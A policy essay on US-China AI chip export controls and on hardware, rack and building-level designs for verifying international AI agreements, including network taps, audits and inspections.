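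Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The short Chinese record of the meeting adds little, according to jacquesthibs. An agreement to keep humans involved would be hard to verify with an enclosure, because counting a chip's operations wouldn't show whether an officer considered the result before acting on it.

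### Countries that import American chips

Countries on better terms with Washington also have to worry about its rules. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for exports of certain advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, a US treaty ally. It did so partly to close a loophole that gave Chinese firms access to the chips, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). The rule also increases scrutiny of sales to independent data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

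China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed the American moves and accused the US of disrupting the global chip supply chain. Singapore was more cautious. Two ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government called Singapore a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their links with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). This polite reply does not show that Singapore would accept a plan to put devices in its data centres. It was responding to a licensing rule, and a small country that depends on American chips has good reason to keep its objections private.

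A hardware licence would let Washington shut down chips a country already owns, while an export licence only lets it block future purchases. Suppose a country has 50,000 imported chips and buys another 20,000 a year. If Washington stops exports, the country misses out on 20,000 new chips in the first year but can keep using the 50,000 it has. If those chips need a new American licence every 18 days, Washington can shut them all down within 18 days by refusing to renew.

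Even an ally that trusts the present American government might not accept machines that American officials could stop. Its hospitals and tax office could rely on them for a decade, and American policy might change several times in that period. Washington allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026 after years of tightening the rules, then in November placed restrictions on sales to five countries where chips had been easier to buy. A government that saw those changes might prefer slower hardware that no foreign official could stop.

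Nvidia warned in 2025 that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". China's reaction to the H20 partly supports this, since a bill that had not passed helped provoke an official investigation. But China also wanted to reduce its imports for other reasons, so its reaction is a poor guide to how Brazil or Thailand would respond.

Nvidia's sales do not yet show that customers elsewhere are leaving. Its data centre revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, while Congress was considering the tracking bill. Licensed sales to China contributed $2.4 billion, or about 2%. Customers might still leave if tracking became compulsory. The shortage of AI chips also gives even unhappy customers a reason to keep buying, so countries could gradually lose trust but not switch suppliers until a good alternative became available.

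Tracking might help some importers, because American officials might otherwise refuse an export licence. A Singaporean data centre that could show its chips had not moved would have a better case for buying more. But location checks might not be precise enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. The November rule also covers remote use of the chips, and location checks would not identify remote users. To identify them, American officials would need information about the data centre's customers, which a host government might find more intrusive than a location check.

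### What an open, jointly inspected enclosure would answer

Governments may object to controls in imported chips because the seller might have hidden access, because somebody could shut the chips down, or because the rules bind the buyer but not the seller. Under the joint designs proposed in 2025, the buyer's engineers could read the full design of an enclosure, watch the factory and test random devices.

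Such an enclosure would be most useful for preventing hidden access. The jointly examined guarantee processor could block any secret message from the AI chip reporting its location. A Chinese company could get some of this protection without any agreement by putting H20s behind its own gateway and recording all traffic in and out. The remaining danger is a hidden function that needs no outside message, such as one that makes the chip fail on a certain date or one that responds to a pattern in data the owner has loaded.

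Joint inspection can show that a device has no shutdown function, provided that the inspectors also check what software updates could add. This would address the fear of a remote switch if an agreement required only reports from the device. But some agreements would rely on licences that expire, so whoever issued them could shut down the buyer's chips by refusing to renew them. Inspectors could confirm that the mechanism worked as described, but the buyer would still depend on the issuer. Sharing the licensing keys among several countries would help only if the buyer trusted enough of them to keep its chips running during a dispute with the United States.

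A tamper-responding casing raises a similar problem, because a false alarm could destroy the chips without anyone sending a command. Engineers from both sides could reduce the risk by testing the casing together. Negotiators would still have to decide who would pay for the destroyed chips and how quickly the owner could replace them, particularly if the replacements needed an export licence from the state that designed the alarm.

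Technical design alone cannot correct unequal obligations. China could inspect all of the guarantee processor's code and still object that the device was compulsory in Shanghai but absent in Virginia. Smaller importers would have the same complaint, and they might also have no vote on changes to the rules. The agreement itself would have to correct the inequality, for example by requiring the same devices and inspections in the data centres of every state that signed.

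### Would the United States accept the same device?

Huizenga's amendment to the defence bill applies to American chips abroad but exempts those at home. The exemption makes sense for a rule against smuggling, because a chip in the United States has not reached a forbidden country, but it gives other governments no assurance about how the United States uses its own chips. If China passed a similar law, requiring every AI chip that Huawei exported to report its location to a ministry in Beijing while exempting chips inside China, American officials would probably call this espionage and ban the chips.

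The United States has accepted intrusive inspections at a rocket motor plant in Utah and in its chemical industry, but refused them for biological laboratories, partly to protect military and commercial secrets. An AI data centre could contain both kinds of secret in the same racks.

Equal treatment would also mean letting Chinese engineers help design or test hardware for American data centres. If each side designed the casings for the other's chips, American companies would run their best models inside Chinese casings. A backdoor in the casing might matter less than one in the AI chip, but American officials would find this arrangement as hard to accept as Chinese officials find Nvidia's assurances.

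Identical devices could still put the two countries at unequal risk. Suppose the United States had ten million sealed chips and China had two million, and each country issued the other's licences. If both refused to renew them, the United States would lose five times as many chips as China. Any unregistered chips in China would make the imbalance worse. The United States would therefore have more reason to accept devices that only report, and China would also find such devices easier to accept after the H20 dispute.

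Aarne and Petrie's model of two rivals suggests that America's lead gives it another reason to refuse, unless it fears a catastrophe or wins large concessions. Trump said in November that superintelligence "may be too super", which suggests some concern about the danger, but he did not commit to allowing foreign seals in American data centres. If his government decided it needed to verify what Huawei's chips were doing, it would have to offer China something in return, and Beijing's most obvious request would be access to American machines.

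The two governments could start with machines that neither minds showing the other. Each might seal a few racks used for weather forecasting or disaster planning and let the other's engineers inspect them. These uses are close to the areas of cooperation that Qing Yuan recommends. Both governments would learn how often the seals give false alarms and how long repairs take, without exposing a military model. A successful trial would not prove that either government would open its most important data centres, but refusing even this trial would suggest an objection that goes beyond protecting secrets.

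## 2025 to 2026: moving the boundary from the chip to the building

Nvidia has fought controls inside its chips, and Chinese officials fear that some are already there. Leaving the chip unchanged and monitoring the cables, racks and buildings around it would avoid part of both objections. Researchers have worked out several designs for such a boundary since mid-2025, mostly to get round the technical problem that rivals have no good way to trust each other's chips. But these designs would also shift much of the political burden from chip designers to the companies and governments that run data centres.

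### Six layers of verification

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues described six ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 interviews with experts and covers only large-scale AI work, in which thousands of chips run for months. Each method would produce its own evidence, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

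| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records that the chip makes of its own work | The Verifier may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips or servers | The strongest version needs new hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
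| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Staff can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries find the results hard to check |

A chip that records its own work gives the most detailed evidence, but its security is doubtful. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, so a serious one could force owners to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. At that price per chip, replacing the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts would cost about $600 billion.

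Taps and sensors would work with existing machines, but they observe the chip only from outside and would miss small amounts of undeclared work. Baker's group thinks missing that work would be most tolerable in the early years of an agreement, while dangerous AI still takes a great deal of computing. Less error would be acceptable as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

The three layers that depend on people need almost no new technology. Public lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, any of whom could in principle report a violation, although the number may fall as AI takes over engineering work. A government would have to let a rival's officials meet its AI engineers regularly, and perhaps let those officials offer the engineers rewards for reporting violations. Some governments would find that harder to accept than a sealed rack,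 so these layers may not be the easiest to negotiate even though they are the quickest to set up.

### A design without a jointly trusted chip

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system built mainly on network taps. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes building very powerful AI under present conditions would probably kill everyone. His paper is a working draft, and he invites engineers and diplomats to point out its mistakes.

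He wants a system that governments could install on existing hardware in weeks or months, using components already on sale. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the machines it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For $600 billion worth of chips, those limits would be $60 billion and $6 billion. Only the lower limit is within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guessed the industry would tolerate without regulation.

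Cankaya assumes that two hostile states will never both trust a complicated chip. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, he writes, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his system, each side relies on processors from its own country and checks what the other side's processors send out. The only parts both sides need to trust are simple physical ones, such as an optical splitter. One type of splitter is made of fused glass fibres, so that light entering through one fibre leaves through two. It has no circuits where something could be hidden, and either side can examine it under a microscope.

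*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the taps. A gateway would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would reduce the data passing through to hashes, the short strings that Harack and colleagues use as commitments, and send only those to the Verifier. It would also rewrite some of the numbers in each packet's header, because the Prover could otherwise hide messages in them. Both sides would contribute to the random choice of new numbers, so neither could control it.

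Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret calculation from leaving the building, but it would not prevent the calculation itself. It works only if the results have no other way out, so the design depends on others to guard the building.

In Cankaya's own draft, people, cameras or sensors would watch the perimeter at all times and record who enters and which devices they touch. Inspectors would examine a random selection of splitters, sensors and seals, but would not need to look inside an AI chip. The Prover could insist on inspection teams from several backgrounds whose members watched one another for spying. The Prover might still try to smuggle data past the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the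 parts needed to limit such smuggling to a very low rate would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster, in a building that also has guards and unannounced inspections.

### One message, from rack to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a question of a chatbot running in a monitored pod. Here is what would happen to the answer in Cankaya's design, and what each side would learn.

1. The question enters the pod, and the answer leaves, over a cable with a tap on it. The customer and the Prover can read both. The tap also handles the traffic, so the Prover has to check everything the tap sends out.
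2. The tap turns groups of packets into hashes without knowing where one message ends and the next begins. The Verifier has learned nothing yet.
3. The Prover's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on as a fresh signal. Splitters let each side check what the other sent. The Prover recalculates the hashes to make sure they carry nothing else. The Verifier now knows that some data crossed the boundary, and perhaps roughly how much, but not whether it was a conversation or a file.
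4. The Prover stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each stretch contained. It may give the Verifier a version with labels such as "file download".
5. Days or years later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers this answer. The Prover learns which traffic the Verifier wants to check but can no longer change it.
6. The Prover copies the question, the answer and the model into an isolated area of its own data centre. This area holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The Verifier's computers can now read everything, but its staff can't.
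7. Each group checks the data against the hash and runs the model again to see whether it gives the same answer. It then checks whether the agreement allows this model and this use.
8. If the groups agree, both sides receive the result. For a permitted answer, the Verifier learns only that the sample passed. For a forbidden one, it may also learn which hashes cover the suspicious data, but it does not see the text.

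Harack and colleagues would have sent encrypted records to a data centre in a neutral country. If the records stay on site, no third country has to host them or could seize them. But the Prover must admit its rival's computers and let them process its most valuable model. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from the audit area could matter, and putting an audit area in every data centre creates more places for a leak.

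*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, points out that the number of checks depends on how rare a violation the Verifier wants to catch, not on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the Verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the traffic breaks the rules. For a service that answers 100 million questions a day, that could still be 100,000 forbidden answers a day. If the checks were repeated daily for a year and still found nothing, the limit would fall to about 270 a day. The method is therefore much better at detecting widespread misuse than at finding a few answers that helped somebody build a weapon.

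Training is harder to audit because it uses many connected chips and can run for a long time between saved versions of the model, so repeating one stretch might tie up the whole data centre. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that newer training methods, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally, might let auditors repeat one group's work.

Computers can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether an answer helped a fraudster takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors might make that judgement. He cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude used power use and similar readings to determine whether chips were training a model or running one. A Chinese host would probably not accept an American model as inspector, and models from three countries might often disagree about borderline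 answers. Under Cankaya's rules, if the inspectors disagree, the result stays in the audit area and an investigation begins.

Ordinary faults could start investigations too, because a cosmic ray can change a bit and make an honest record fail its check. The agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every fault as cheating, but excusing every fault would let a cheat blame the equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to test for false alarms beforehand and agree on a procedure for resolving them, but he does not specify one.

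Customers would also lose some privacy, because the Prover has to be able to produce their conversations for as long as the Verifier may ask for them. This could conflict with privacy law or with a company's promise to delete the conversations. Keeping the records on site would help protect them from the rival state, but not from the Prover's own government.

### What could be ready, and when

In April 2026 Ansari used published work to rate how ready 20 hardware mechanisms were for deployment. Ansari rated physical inspection and coarse monitoring of a site's power use as deployable now, and software location checks and chip registers as near-term. In Ansari's judgement, counting operations on the chip, guarantee processors and licences enforced by hardware all need research and development, and a scheme requiring several governments to sign before a training run can start is speculative.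 Ansari did not rate network taps separately, so the study cannot be used to check Cankaya's hope of installing them within months.

*Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that controls inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. Ansari uses these estimates, so work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari thinks governments' leverage over chip production could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones, partly because more countries will learn to make advanced chips. Controls inside the chip might arrive too late for a few governments to impose them on the whole market.

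The rating for inspections means only that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Governments could still find a full inspection system hard to run. Ansari notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The study also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding AI audits, which include short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests, are not yet feasible.

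In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a forbidden computing project could become before enforcement failed. They gave no development times. They think states could keep monitored chips within the rules, because inspectors would have constant access and the operator could cut power to the building as a last resort. They worry more about hidden chips. Satellites and other methods can usually find an unconcealed data centre with the power of at least 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and a state trying to hide its chips might conceal a considerably larger site.

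Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which they say may become the limit before the technology does, and did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter most for their confidence about monitored chips, because that confidence assumes a state would admit inspectors permanently and switch off its machines if monitoring failed.

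The political difficulty also depends on how many buildings the agreement covers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes inspecting only the largest clusters while taking care to protect trade secrets. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would start monitoring at the equivalent of just 16 H100s, or two standard servers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It would gather chips into monitored facilities, which would reduce the number of sites but force many owners to move their machines. Scher and colleagues note that governments already monitor many private businesses continuously, though this is less reassuring when the monitors answer to a rival government.

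### Chip, rack and building compared

Suppose each chip carries a licence that expires, while racks and buildings have monitors that can only report. Some of the deployment times have published estimates. The other entries follow from how the designs work.

| | Chip | Rack or pod | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | 5½ to 8 years, including the spread of new chips | Weeks or months for taps, if Cankaya's goal is realistic; under two years to design and test one version of a retrofitted flexHEG | Almost immediate for visits and cameras; a few months for a demonstration gateway |
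| Secrets exposed | Chip designs and factory methods | Server hardware, cabling and repairs | Layout, location and staff movements; audits also bring models and data into contact with the rival's computers |
| Inspectors needed | Mainly at chip factories | At installation and repairs | At the perimeter all the time, with random visits inside |
| Power over the owner | High, because the licence issuer can stop the chip | Low | Low, unless the agreement lets inspectors order a shutdown |
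| Cost of leaving | Loss of the chips when their licences expire | Political penalties, but the chips keep working | Political penalties, but the chips keep working |

The last two rows depend more on the settings than on where the boundary lies. A rack could need a licence too, and a chip could only count operations. But an owner who dislikes remote control has a good reason to prefer a guarded building, because the guards can leave without disabling anything. This is a disadvantage for the Verifier, which could not slow down a state that had expelled the inspectors.

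### Guards in place of trusted chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same work, inspections could begin almost at once but would need a tighter and more detailed agreement, whereas secure chips would remove the need for continuing access to data centres.

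Securing the building instead of the chip protects chip makers' secrets well. Under Cankaya's system, Nvidia could hide its designs from Chinese engineers and keep selling the same products. TSMC would not have to let officials from rival countries follow a new security feature through its factory. But a guarded building gives the Verifier no information about chips elsewhere, so chip companies would still have to open their production and sales records.

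Guards alone can't replace trusted chips. A guard can confirm that nobody has moved a cable, but can't see what a chip is calculating. That requires taps and audit computers, which contain processors. Cankaya's system removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, but each side still needs processors it trusts itself. By his standard, a state should distrust any processor it did not make and assemble at home. The United States and China could probably meet that standard for simple devices. Many smaller countries could not, and would have to rely on another state's equipment to check compliance with a treaty they had signed.

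Data centre owners would bear most of the burden that chip makers escaped. If each site needed six foreign monitors on duty at all hours, it would take about 30 people to cover shifts and leave, as many as the INF Treaty allowed the Americans at Votkinsk. A hundred sites would need 3,000. The INF Treaty needed only one such post in each country, and its inspectors stayed outside the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host's representatives accompany inspectors continuously, as in nuclear arms control, which would require still more staff. The host would have good reason to worry about spies among the monitors, whoever employed them.

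Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes how verification could start without a treaty. A data centre could combine remote attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls to prove its condition to customers and regulators. Companies might pay for this to win customers' trust. Governments could not yet require it, because nobody has written precise standards. A company that already had the equipment could join a treaty more cheaply, but admitting a rival state's officials would be a much larger concession than proving to customers that the building is secure.

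*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two options for states that trust neither the chips nor the monitors. The owner could give its rival full visibility into what its chips are doing, or switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors can check an unplugged machine without trusted electronics and without learning anything about the owner's models, but the owner cannot use it.
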